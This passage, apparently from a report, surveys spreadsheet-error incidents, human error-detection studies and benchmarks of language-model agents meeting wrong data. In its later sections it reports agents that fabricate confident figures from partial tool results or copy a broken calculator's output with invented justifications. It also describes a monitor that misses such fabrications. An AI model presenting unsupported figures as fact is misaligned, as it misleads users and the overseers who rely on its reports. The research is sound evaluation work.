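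TransAlta's loss in 2003 began much like the payment run. The power company was bidding for contracts tied to congestion on New York's transmission lines, and someone misaligned the bids while pasting them into a spreadsheet. TransAlta ended up with more contracts than it wanted, at higher prices than it intended. The market's rules didn't allow it to withdraw a bid, and according to Pryor (2003), the company noticed the mistake only when it was told the outcome. Thorne and Collins put the cost at $24 million, a figure Pryor gives in Canadian dollars.

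In Norway, the wrong date went into the calculation of the benchmark that the fund's mandate requires it to use. Ingram's *He entered the wrong date and lost $92 million* quotes the Financial Times's explanation that the fund ended up with slightly too much in US bonds relative to bonds elsewhere. This mix of investments cost the fund 980 million kroner, although no payment went to the wrong party. That was a small sum for the fund. La Página's *El banco de Noruega perdió 86 millones de euros* reports that it reduced gains of about 118 billion kroner to about 117 billion.

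The shifted row that sent Sutter County $105 million instead of $25 million affected 11 California counties, all with names beginning with S. Sutter's auditor-controller told CBS News that the state had accidentally added a row to an Excel file, so counties received one another's money (*California county returns millions of dollars after state sent incorrect school funds*). Stanislaus County received the money meant for Sonoma, the county just before it in the alphabet (Jefferson Public Radio, *Shasta, Siskiyou among 11 California county education offices mistakenly underpaid or overpaid*, 2026). The amounts fit a shift of one row. If Stanislaus was due the $105 million that went to Sutter and received $45 million meant for Sonoma, it would have been short by $60 million, which is the shortfall CBS News reports. A shift like this can leave the total unchanged, as it did in the payment run.

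Thorne and Collins write that Sutter County caught the error by noticing the windfall, but the state began correcting it well before the county repaid the money in March. The controller's office says that the problem came to light on January 28 and that the underpaid counties had their money by January 30. The overpaid counties were public bodies, so the state could easily find them, and they agreed to pay the money back, though Sutter kept more than $200,000 in interest.

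During a routine update in March 2026, the city of Austin, Texas, uploaded a spreadsheet to its payroll system with a "non-required data field" left blank, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Hundreds of City of Austin employees overpaid in error, totaling $1.4M*. The system then overrode its existing data on which jobs were exempt from overtime, Talk1370's *Payroll glitch results in $1.4 million in overpayments at City of Austin* reports. The city overpaid about 675 employees by a total of $1.4 million, or roughly $2,000 each, and is making them repay it. The mistake lay in how the payroll system handled the blank, which it could have ignored. Someone who checked only the spreadsheet would have had little reason to count an optional empty field as an error.

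### Does the use matter more than the slip?

Thorne and Collins argue that the size of an error rarely explains why it becomes a disaster. They put more weight on the spreadsheet's *criticality*, the importance of the decision it makes or supports.

In 1995 an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left the minus sign off a $1.3 billion loss, which threw off the estimated payout to shareholders by about $2.6 billion. The error was far larger than any of the four above, but the figure was still an estimate, so Fidelity had to withdraw a promised dividend rather than recover money it had already paid. In a separate incident, someone at Norway's wealth fund mistakenly bought too many shares, the price rose, and the fund gained 582 million kroner, according to Sawt Beirut. The fund's deputy head said it "could just as well have ended up in a loss".

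Their direct comparison is weaker because it can't separate the size of an error from the importance of the spreadsheet. They contrast Conviviality, a British drinks group where a £5.2 million arithmetic error contributed to the company's collapse, with Snyder County in Pennsylvania, where a similar kind of error led to the discovery of about $330,000 in unexpected revenue. Conviviality was already fragile, so its circumstances clearly mattered, but its error was also many times larger.

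The way cases reached the archive is also a problem, because nearly all of them did noticeable harm, and a spreadsheet that does noticeable harm was almost certainly important to somebody. To test the claim, researchers would have to rate a company's spreadsheets by importance first, then record the errors in all of them and see which led to losses. Thorne and Collins didn't do this, and they had no group of harmless errors for comparison.

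The weak form of the claim is nearly true by definition, because a wrong number that nobody acts on can't cause a wrong payment. The stronger form, that an error's size seldom matters, remains unproven. Within a single payment file, an extra zero costs more than an extra dollar. Large errors may be easier to notice, as an $80 million windfall was in Sutter County, while small ones can continue for years. But a large error can also go unnoticed if nobody compares the payment with what it should have been. Crypto.com sent a customer A$10.5 million instead of a small refund because someone had entered an account number in the payment field, and the company didn't notice for seven months.

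The cases suggest asking two questions before letting an agent act on a spreadsheet. The first is whether the firm can cancel the action, which TransAlta couldn't. The second is whether the recipient will return money sent to the wrong place, as California's counties did. The answers could differ for two agents that read the same cell. An agent that drafts a bid for a trader to review creates much less risk than one that submits the bid, even though the file and its error rate are identical.

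A wrong cell can also stay harmless until the people who know to correct for it leave. In 2026 the Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race, was about 37 metres too short because a spreadsheet gave the wrong position for the starting barrier. Experienced staff had known about the error and corrected for it without changing the file. When they left, their successors followed the spreadsheet. An agent that takes over a clerk's work is in the same position as those successors.

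### What a list of disasters can't show

The archive can't supply an error rate or show how often spreadsheet errors cause harm, because it leaves out the errors that never reached the press. Thorne and Collins think people probably correct most errors before they matter. That may well be true, but we can't tell from an archive of 121 failures.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The archive has 16 incidents from 1995 to 2009 and 42 from 2020 to 2026. But the first list of 101 cases grew as the press reported them, whereas Thorne and Collins added 28 from mid-2024 onwards by deliberately searching for them. Some of the increase therefore comes from more active searching. The same applies to the rise in hidden-data incidents, which the paper highlights as its clearest trend.

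Even the mix of causes may be misleading. Governments have to disclose many of their mistakes, while a private firm that pays a supplier twice can ask for the money back and tell nobody. A mistake of a few thousand dollars in an ordinary payment run would almost never reach the archive. Agents handling invoices will probably make this kind of mistake most often. Estimating how many they will make requires error rates from audits and evidence on how many errors the reader catches.

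## How well people and models find errors when asked

Researchers usually measure a *detection rate*, the share of existing errors that an inspector finds, by planting known errors in a spreadsheet and asking people to look for them. These inspectors know that the file contains mistakes and have no other task, so they are probably more alert than a clerk or an agent who opens a spreadsheet to pay suppliers.

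Panko reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine such experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. People do better when they proofread for simple spelling mistakes (81%) and much worse when they review program code on their own (20% to 40%). Detection rates also vary widely between errors. In a 2004 study by Anderson that Panko describes, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Half of the errors had detection rates below 40%, and three had rates below 10%. Fewer than 60% of the developers caught even the simplest errors, and nobody found all 14.

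In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) asked 13 professionals, mostly accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students to find and correct 42 errors planted in a three-sheet workbook.

| Type of error | Planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| Data entry, such as a number stored as text | 8 | 68% | 63% |
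| Breach of a company rule, such as overtime for someone not entitled to it | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Clerical, such as a spelling mistake | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% |

The professionals' advantage was largest for errors that required thinking about what a cell was supposed to do, and it almost disappeared for data-entry errors. An earlier experiment by Galletta and colleagues found that experienced users worked faster but caught no more errors. Bishop and McDaid suggest this is because Galletta's participants rated their own expertise. They may be right, but 13 professionals are too few to confirm it.

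Detection rates also depend on what people think they are looking for. In an earlier experiment with a nearly identical workbook, Howe and Simpkin warned 228 students that it might contain spelling mistakes, and the students found 66% of the clerical errors. Bishop and McDaid's participants missed most of the clerical errors in theirs, and most of the professionals considered such errors irrelevant. The same person may therefore do much worse with different instructions.

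### Errors that leave no wrong cell

Omissions are especially hard to find. Panko describes an experiment in which people estimated the cost of building a wall with a crew of two working three eight-hour days. The labour comes to 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours. Someone who forgets the crew size multiplies 3 by 8 and gets 24 hours, which halves the labour cost. An inspector who only reads the workbook can easily miss the error, because the formula works, its references are correct, and 24 hours is a plausible result. Omissions made up 53% of the errors in this experiment, a high share that Panko attributes to the wording of the task.

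To find an omission, the inspector has to go back to the original problem and work out what the spreadsheet should contain. Panko notes that detection is particularly poor when the person misunderstood the situation. A spreadsheet builder who wrongly thinks the crew has one member can check the workbook three times and miss the error, because the workbook matches that belief.

The same problem can occur in a payment run. If the clerk's list includes only four of the five suppliers, every amount on it may be right, and no test of those four rows will reveal the omission. The agent would need a separate list of invoices to know that a supplier was missing.

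### Why authors stop looking

People rarely test a spreadsheet after building it, and overconfidence may be one reason. Brown and Gould asked nine highly experienced developers to build three spreadsheets each. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 63% contained errors, and every developer made at least one error, yet on average they rated themselves "quite confident" of their accuracy.

*Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* describes an experiment in which 80 management information systems students built a two-year income forecast for a company. Thirty-five worked alone and the rest worked in 15 groups of three. Afterwards they estimated the probability that their own spreadsheet contained an error, which is easier to compare with an error rate than a rating is.

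| | Average estimate | Spreadsheets with an error |
|---|---|---|
| People working alone | 18% | 86% |
| Groups of three | 13% | 27% |

The groups were even more confident than the individuals, so their estimates were closer to the truth mainly because they made fewer mistakes. Panko later showed one class the results and asked those who had worked alone whether they thought they were among the few who got it right, and well over half raised their hands.

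In a second experiment, Panko told one set of students, before they started building, what percentage of earlier participants had got the task wrong. The warning was only "modestly successful". A general warning is probably a weak substitute for learning about one's own mistakes. Panko cites research in which expert bridge players, who analyse the result of every hand, judged their chances well, while experienced blackjack dealers did no better than ordinary people. Most spreadsheet authors are more like the dealers. They feel careful because they find and fix a few mistakes, but nobody tells them about the rest. An author's assurance that a workbook is correct is therefore weak evidence for a person or agent relying on it.

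### What a second inspection adds

If one inspector finds 60% of errors, 40% remain. If a second inspector also finds 60%, and is no more likely to miss the errors the first one missed, 16% remain (40% of 40%). In general, *k* independent inspections, each with a detection rate *d*, leave (1 − *d*)ᵏ of the errors.

This calculation is too optimistic when some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose that half the errors are easy, with a detection rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a rate of 30%. The average is still 60%, and one inspection leaves 40% of the errors, but most of those are hard ones. Two inspections leave 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, which is 25% of the total.

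| Inspections | Errors left if all are equally hard | Errors left if half are easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 8% |

The second inspector in this example finds only 38% of the errors the first one missed, despite being just as good. A manager might conclude that the second inspector was careless, or that few errors remained.

Bishop and McDaid's data allow a check on this arithmetic. Bishop and McDaid took every possible group of three students and counted the errors that at least one member had corrected. If each student had corrected 58% of the errors independently of the others, a group would have missed 7% on average. The groups missed 19%, close to the 17% in the right-hand column, evidently because the students were missing many of the same errors.

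The result also agrees with an experiment that Panko ran in 1999. Participants first inspected a spreadsheet alone and then met in groups of three, which found 83% of the errors. All of the improvement came from combining the lists they had already made, so three people who work separately and combine their lists afterwards should do about as well as three people in a meeting. Software companies use three to five people or more for a formal code inspection because a single reviewer finds so few mistakes.

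A second look by the same person may catch almost no additional errors. One formula in Bishop and McDaid's workbook compared spending with a limit of 7,000, although a note on the sheet gave the limit as 70,000. Nearly all the professionals visited the cell exactly twice. Those who corrected it spent an average of about 14 seconds on the first visit and 12 on the second. Five of the 13 corrected the formula, but none did so on the second visit. The students did better on this cell, with 58% correcting it. Bishop and McDaid suspect that the professionals understood the formula's logic so easily that they didn't read the number closely.

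In the previous section's 100-cell calculation, with 1% of cells wrong, two independent inspections would reduce the chance of a wrong result from 63% to 15% if all errors were equally hard to find, or to 22% with the mixture. Both figures assume that inspectors correct every error they find, but inspectors often leave some uncorrected.

### Models told to look for errors

*Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025) introduced FLARE, an early test of whether language models could find and fix errors. One task gives a model the profit-and-loss sheet of a computer chip factory with planted slips, faulty calculations and omissions, such as fixed costs missing from the profit. Another contains four faulty formulas for classifying triangles. A model earns one point for finding each of the four errors and a separate point for fixing it. Each model gets one attempt, with no follow-up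 question.

Thorne also gave models the wall problem, on which people had made many omissions. Sixteen of the 20 models listed got both prices right. This is weak evidence that models avoid omissions, because the problem has been in the research literature since 1998 and they may have seen it in training. Thorne concludes that, across FLARE, models handled straightforward tasks well but often gave plausible wrong answers to tasks with several steps. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and none could open a workbook and explore it as a current agent would.

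*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) is closer to real office work. Finance professionals planted errors in 100 workbooks averaging 21 worksheets each. The instructions didn't say what kinds of errors to look for or where. An agent could run programs, view any sheet and take up to 50 turns before submitting a repaired file.

The best of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, fully repaired 12% of the workbooks. DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired 10%, GPT-5.2 8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7%. But Opus 4.6 produced the right value in 50.4% of the cells that needed to change, so many of its failures were partial repairs. Neither number measures the share of errors it detected. The 50.4% counts cells, and repairing a single bad formula can correct hundreds of them. The 12% is a strict measure, because one unnecessary change anywhere in the file fails the whole attempt, and the automatic comparison may reject a correct solution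 written differently.

There is no human score to compare with these results. Two finance professionals independently solved each task during its preparation, and the team revised or dropped any task on which the two couldn't agree. Experts can therefore solve the tasks, but we don't know how often a typical accountant would fix every error on the first attempt.

Difficulty varied greatly by type of error. Where someone had reversed a plus or minus sign, Opus 4.6 restored 87% of the affected cells. Formulas that displayed an Excel error code were the hardest, and the best model restored only 22% of those cells. Such cells are easy to notice, but the cause may be many steps away, perhaps on another sheet, and the agent still has to work out what the formula should have been.

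The researchers used another AI tool, Claude Code, to classify Opus 4.6's failures. The two largest groups were insufficient inspection of the workbook and changes to the wrong cells. In the debugging tasks, Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 each spent more than 60% of their steps inspecting, yet MiniMax M2.5 repaired only 4% of the workbooks. The share of steps a model spends inspecting is evidently a poor predictor of how much it will find.

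These scores date from March 2026, and newer models have since appeared. In June, the *SpreadsheetBench* leaderboard that Ma, Zhang and colleagues maintain still listed debugging scores for only the original eight models. In July, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, published overall scores, which cover building models and drawing charts as well as debugging (Kimi, 2026). Its own K3 scored 34.8%, Claude Fable 5 34.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 32.4%. Opus 4.6 had scored 34.9% in the original test.

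Kimi ran the models in different harnesses, which can greatly affect scores, so its results don't show that models stopped improving. On a sample of 50 tasks, the original researchers found that GLM-5 scored 15.5% in their own harness, 14.2% in Claude Code and 8.7% in each of two others.

Newer models do better on a related test. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) has 70 questions that professionals might ask a colleague about a workbook or data file. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item on an expert's checklist. Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed on 38.3% of its attempts, 28 percentage points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed on 30.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 7% in the debugging test is therefore probably a poor guide to how well Google's current model would do.

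In *GDP.xlsx*, 14 of the 70 questions require the model to notice that the request contains a wrong figure or that the file can't answer part of it. Eight more involve duplicates, typing errors or similar mess. Garre and colleagues examined four failed attempts closely, and in all four the answer left out something the file contained. One request concerned patients who were housebound or had arthritis. The failed answer missed some of the housebound codes. It also didn't mention that one of the forms had no field for arthritis, which suggests that models, like people, may have trouble noticing what is missing.

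### The same errors in a different order

*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures error discovery separately from repair, using tables from RADAR, a 2025 benchmark by Gu and colleagues. RADAR starts with a clean table and a question about it, then adds missing values, bad values, outliers, inconsistent formats or logical contradictions to the table. The correct answer is based on the table after the errors are properly handled.

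Zhang and colleagues define critical cells as *E* ∩ *D*(*Q*), where *E* is the set of cells with an error that a person can verify and *D*(*Q*) is the set of cells whose values can affect the answer to question *Q*. In a RADAR table of New York taxi trips, for example, a wrong passenger count is critical for the question about the total number of passengers but harmless for the question about the average charge per mile.

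Four paid undergraduates, working in pairs, and one of the researchers identified the critical cells in 154 combinations of table and question. They also decided whether the table contained enough evidence to correct each affected row or an analyst should leave it out.

In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues moved the faulty rows without changing their contents. The right answer stayed the same because none of the questions depended on row order. They tested Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5 Mini on 60 of the combinations and counted a success only when a model identified every critical row.

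| Model, reading the table as text | Faulty rows near the top | Faulty rows near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% |

Success was also 8 to 16 percentage points lower when the faulty rows were spread out than when they were together. In most of these extra failures, the model probably missed only one or two rows. Qwen Plus, for example, found 82% of the critical rows on average when they were together and 77% when they were far apart, but its rate of finding all of them fell from 72% to 56%. An agent that pays everyone on a list will still make a wrong payment if it misses one row out of five.

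Both effects were smaller when the models could inspect the table with Python code, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This makes sense, because a program that tests every row treats the first and last alike. Without such a program, a model checking an alphabetical list of suppliers would be more likely to catch errors for some suppliers than for others because of their names.

A reviewer could identify every error in *E* from the table and the question, but couldn't identify the payment run's swapped amounts for Birch Paper and Cedar Tools that way. Rearranging the rows therefore wouldn't help.

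Zhang and colleagues based a workflow called Geometry-Balanced Discovery and Intervention (GBDI) on the effect of row order. A model inspects five randomly shuffled copies of the table in separate sessions, and software merges its reports into one list of suspected errors. An agent then checks each one against the original table, makes any changes it considers justified, and answers the question.

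Qwen Plus found every critical row in 58.9% of cases when it read the data five times in the original order, and in 78.7% when it read shuffled copies five times. The researchers had set Qwen Plus to vary its output as little as possible, so its five readings of the original order were much like the accountants' second visits to the same cell.

But even shuffled readings tended to miss the same rows, because some errors were hard for Qwen Plus wherever they appeared. A single reading found 72% of the critical rows on average. If the misses had been independent, all five readings would have missed about 0.2% of those rows, but they all missed 14%. Most of the improvement came from the second reading, and the gains after the third were small.

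The extra readings also produced more false alarms. The human reviewers had found no error that could affect the answer in 13 of the 154 combinations, but Qwen Plus reported at least one suspicious row in 10 of those 13 when the workflow merged five shuffled readings. Keeping only rows reported in at least two readings reduced the false alarms slightly, but it also lowered the rate of complete discovery from 78.7% to 68.8%. People raise false alarms too, as the researchers did in the 25-file audit.

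### Finding an error and handling it

Suppose an invoice lists 10 units at $45 each and a total of $540. The line must contain a mistake, because 10 × 45 is 450. But the supplier may have sent 12 units, charged $54 each, or miscalculated the total. An inspector can therefore detect the error without knowing what the firm owes.

The second experiment by Zhang and colleagues measured how much difficulty remains at this point. They gave models the 154 questions with three versions of each table. The first was the original. In the second, a label marked every critical cell as a verified error, and the instructions told the model to correct the value if the table supported a replacement and to leave out the row if not. In the third, the reviewers' corrections were already in place. These are the shares of correct answers when the models could run code:

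| Model | Original table | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

Models that could run code answered the questions easily when the tables were repaired. Yet marking every error raised accuracy by only 8 to 11 points, and the true improvement could have been zero. Supplying the repairs added another 39 to 59 points. Without code, accuracy was much lower even on repaired tables, between 29% and 68%, presumably because the models had to do the calculations themselves.

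The experiment's design may explain some of the gap. The label put text around each wrong value, which can turn a number into a string that a program can't sum. An answer would also count as wrong if the model handled a doubtful row reasonably but differently from the benchmark. These effects are unlikely to account for all 39 to 59 points, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure them separately. The three models were far from the strongest available in late 2026, and a stronger one might need less help.

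Across five models, GBDI's workflow raised the share of correct answers by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points over an agent that received the table without the inspections, and the improvement was statistically clear for four of them. For Qwen Plus, switching from repeated to shuffled readings increased complete discovery of the critical rows by 20 points but correct answers by only about 4, a gain that could be due to chance. Even when the merged list contained every critical row, Qwen Plus got 39 of 111 answers wrong.

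Better instructions for handling errors improved a model's answers even when it got no more help finding them. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen Plus the same lists of suspected errors with either general guidance or detailed rules for recovering values, reading inconsistent formats and checking its work. On RADAR's full set of 313 questions, the detailed rules raised accuracy from 58.5% to 64.9%. Much of the improvement came from tables with inconsistent formats, which can be fixed by following an exact rule.

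Professionals had the same trouble in Bishop and McDaid's experiment. One formula took a figure from the wrong cell on another sheet and multiplied it by four. Eleven of the 13 professionals noticed that it was wrong, but only five corrected it, and the other six replaced it with another wrong formula. An experiment that recorded only detection would have scored them 85% on this cell, although only 38% of them corrected it.

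Finding an error and handling it are separate skills. The difference matters more for an agent that pays suppliers than for one that answers questions. Leaving a doubtful row out of an average may change the result very little, but leaving it out of a payment run means a supplier doesn't get paid. A wrong repair can also do new damage. When Qwen Plus was given the detailed rules instead of general guidance, 47 wrong answers became right, but 27 right answers became wrong.

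## What agents do with wrong data that looks right

Unlike the people and models in those tests, an agent on a payment run isn't told to look for errors. Six recent models in *SleuthBench* (2026) were right 84% of the time when asked directly about faults in a table, but agents that meet a wrong value mid-task, unprompted, usually carry on as if it were right.

### A broken calculator and a false document

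Early experiments used errors that models could have caught using their own knowledge. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with the output of a broken calculator. The calculator changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign, and gave no error message. The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy was up to 47% lower than when they solved the problems unaided.

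The models did better when they only had to accept or reject the calculator's answer. GPT-4 judged at least 91% of the answers correctly, and the larger models often spotted wrong results for calculations they couldn't do themselves. Errors were easier to spot when more characters differed from the right answer, while the numerical size of the error mattered less.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested facts instead of sums in *ClashEval*. They asked six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, and supplied a document in which they had changed the answer. On questions the models answered correctly without the document, GPT-4o switched to the document's false answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. The models accepted small changes more often than large ones. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation.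 The right answer is 30 mg. GPT-4o repeated the document's figure when it was 45 mg, but when it was 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, its own wrong answer from memory.

Later models also follow false documents. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that when the accompanying passage was false or misleading, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63% of questions right and three Claude models got 76% to 79% right. Gemini may have been at a disadvantage because it had written the false passages.

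A model that always ignored documents would avoid these mistakes but be useless for looking things up. In ClashEval, GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed the document about 90% of the time when it was right and their own answer was wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues that no fixed rule works everywhere, because the right choice depends on how often documents in a given setting are correct and what other evidence the model has.

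The same reasoning applies to a payment run. Suppose that 99% of the amounts in a firm's workbooks are right, and that an amount ten times a supplier's usual one turns up in one in 1,000 correct entries and half of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 entries, 99 correct ones and 500 wrong ones will have a tenfold amount, so such an amount is wrong about 83% of the time. An agent that can see past payments should therefore stop at Birch Paper's $31,900. If the agent sees only the workbook, it can't make that comparison, and it can't work out what the firm owes Birch Paper the way a model can redo a sum. It can rely only on the 99% accuracy rate, so trusting the cell is a reasonable bet.

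### How often agents notice in the middle of a task

Kraishan tested agents on longer tasks in which they had a goal to pursue. The 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that simulates file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and other services. The simulated services run as real programs, so a researcher can inspect what an agent changed. Kraishan tested three pairs of models, one pair each from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Each pair had an ordinary model and a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

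Each model attempted every task twice without a fault and twice with each of four faults. The two Claude models then repeated everything with an extra instruction, for a total of 1,920 trials. Three of the faults were obvious: a timeout, a missing tool, and an error message about an unknown parameter. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. In some trials the agent never made a call that would have triggered the fault, which left 1,694 trials to analyse.

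Another model measured noticing by reading the tool's result and the agent's next message, then classifying whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This judge wasn't told which trials contained a fault. Its labels matched a human's on 86% of the 92 trials that both coded.

| What the tool did | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
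| Returned an explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 88–94% |
| Returned a plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 46–71% |
| Worked normally | 306 | 26.8% | 18–37% |

The rates for the three faults that produced error messages were within one percentage point of one another, even though an agent should retry after a timeout and make a new plan when a tool is missing. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message much more than to the content of a result.

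The 58.8% overstates how many silent errors the agents detected, because they also raised problems in about a quarter of the trials where the tool had worked. Some of the reports in the silent-error trials must have been false alarms of the same kind. Let *d* be the chance that an agent really detects the wrong value, and let *f* be the chance that it would have raised a problem anyway. If the two are independent, the share of trials with a report is *d* + (1 − *d*) × *f*. Setting this equal to 0.588, with *f* at 0.268, gives

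*d* = (0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) = 0.44

So agents really detected about 44% of the silent errors. The same correction lowers detection of loud errors only slightly, from 91% to 88%.

This calculation assumes that false alarms are as common in trials with a wrong value as in trials without one, and that they are equally likely whether or not the agent finds the real error. True detection is 59% if an agent raises false alarms only in trials where it would also have found the real error, and 32% if it raises them only in trials where it would have missed it. The confidence intervals in the table add uncertainty. Even so, 44% is a better starting point than 58.8%. It is also lower than the 60% average that Panko reports for people who were looking for spreadsheet errors, although the two kinds of test use errors too different to compare closely.

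Failing to notice a wrong value did surprisingly little damage in these tasks. Kraishan compared the final state of each simulated service with the state the same model had reached without a fault. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, and a run with a silent error matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. Kraishan's explanation for the small effect of silent errors is that an agent may report a wrong value without using it to change anything. That is little reassurance for a payment run, where the agent pays the amount it reads.

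### When only half the rows arrive

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford graded the answers agents gave after a fault. Their testbed, RetryRealistic, has real files with real access permissions, real databases and a small web server. The agents had eight tools and 30 tasks, and every task had another route to the right answer if the obvious one failed. The researchers used nine types of fault, some of which cleared up on half of retries. Others, including the one that returned only part of the data, recurred on every retry.

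In one task, the agent had to add up a company's revenue, and the right answer was $48,750. The tool returned only half the rows. The agent added them up correctly and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", which a manager would have no reason to doubt.

The researchers tested four models in 2,100 runs with a fault. They classified each answer as correct, an honest failure (the agent gave no result or admitted that the data was unavailable), or a *fabrication*, their term for a wrong or unsupported answer presented as fact.

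| Agent | Fabrication | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 17.3% | 45.6% | 37.1% |

Claude Haiku was right almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so an agent's success rate does not reliably indicate how it fails.

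The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool returned partial data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabrication, the highest rate for any fault. When the system denied permission to open a file, 15.3% of runs ended in a fabrication and 78.1% in an honest failure. The 38.3% probably understates the problem, because the partial-data fault had no effect in 84 of the 307 runs, for example when the result had only one row to begin with.

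The researchers attribute the difference to silent ingestion, since an agent can mistake half a table for a whole one, while a refusal contains no data to mistake. Their best evidence is an experiment that varied only what the tool returned, keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after an explicit refusal. The content of the result must have caused these differences.

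Their evidence from retries is weaker. In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 28% of those runs ended in a fabrication. But an agent that doesn't repeat a call may still have noticed the gap and turned to another source. The researchers also found fabrications in 7% of runs where the agent retried a visibly failing call three or more times, compared with 21% where it retried at most once. But the low-retry group includes all the partial-data runs, because a call that returns half the rows doesn't visibly fail, and those runs raise the group's rate.

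### A monitor that checks the answer

The same researchers tried to catch fabrications with a monitor built around Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. Once an error message has appeared, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks whether the main figures appear in any tool result and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. Sonnet then checks whether the agent is answering a different question from the one it was given. If an answer fails, the agent gets one chance to revise it.

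The monitor reduced fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. The code checks alone reduced fabrications to 13.4%. An early version that only asked a model whether each answer was made up rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 and 46 of its 118 rejections). Checking figures against tool results works better because it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

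The monitor helped much less with partial data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. With the code checks alone, the rate was 40.7%. The full monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. With the $32,000 total, for example, it had nothing to act on, because no error message triggered a review of the agent's steps and the figure was the sum of the rows the agent received. The monitor would also approve the payment to Birch Paper, because $31,900 is exactly what the workbook contains.

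The monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps. For Claude Haiku, it reduced fabrications by 6.9 percentage points but also reduced correct answers by 5.7 points.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these two experiments were small or old by late 2026. The closest test of stronger models is *RITE*, which uses nine real workflows from an e-commerce business, such as choosing products to recommend. The researchers replayed a recorded workflow up to a chosen step, then gave the agent the right value, a plausible wrong one or an explicit failure, and let it continue. They tested ten models at 167 such points. The first three columns of results show how often the agent completed the task.

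| Model | Right value | Explicit failure | Plausible wrong value | Noticed the wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 50.7% | 40.3% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 52.6% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| Range for all ten | 71.6–82.7% | 50.7–56.4% | 27.7–40.3% | 20.8–33.6% |

A silent error cut success roughly in half. The detection rates are lower than Kraishan's partly because *RITE* defines detection more strictly. An agent counts as having noticed only if it identifies the problem and then does something about it, such as calling the tool again. Even when the failure was explicit, agents met this standard only 47% to 59% of the time. The success rates may be too low, because an automatic judge graded the answers. In a sample of 100 runs, a majority of human reviewers accepted 89 answers, while the judge accepted 69.

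A wrong value can change how an agent interprets other data. In one case, a user had spent a long time on an article about stocks, but the altered record labelled it as an article about cats. The user's video history contained nothing about finance or pets. GLM-5.2 treated the lack of finance videos as evidence that the user was interested in pets and recommended cat litter.

Agents noticed 34% of the shifted numbers but only 10% of the categories that were too broad or too narrow. The researchers left out stale values because an agent that sees only the old value cannot tell that it is out of date.

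Agents can miss stale data even when the date is visible. *AgentCheck* (2026) asked five agents for India's current population and gave them a 2011 census figure. Three reported it as current, while the other two read the year and found a later number. All five agents did worst on stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. Agents can also miss that something important is missing. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) deleted a marker from a scientific dataset, and Claude agents flagged its absence in only 24% of runs. Most runs still gave the expected answer.

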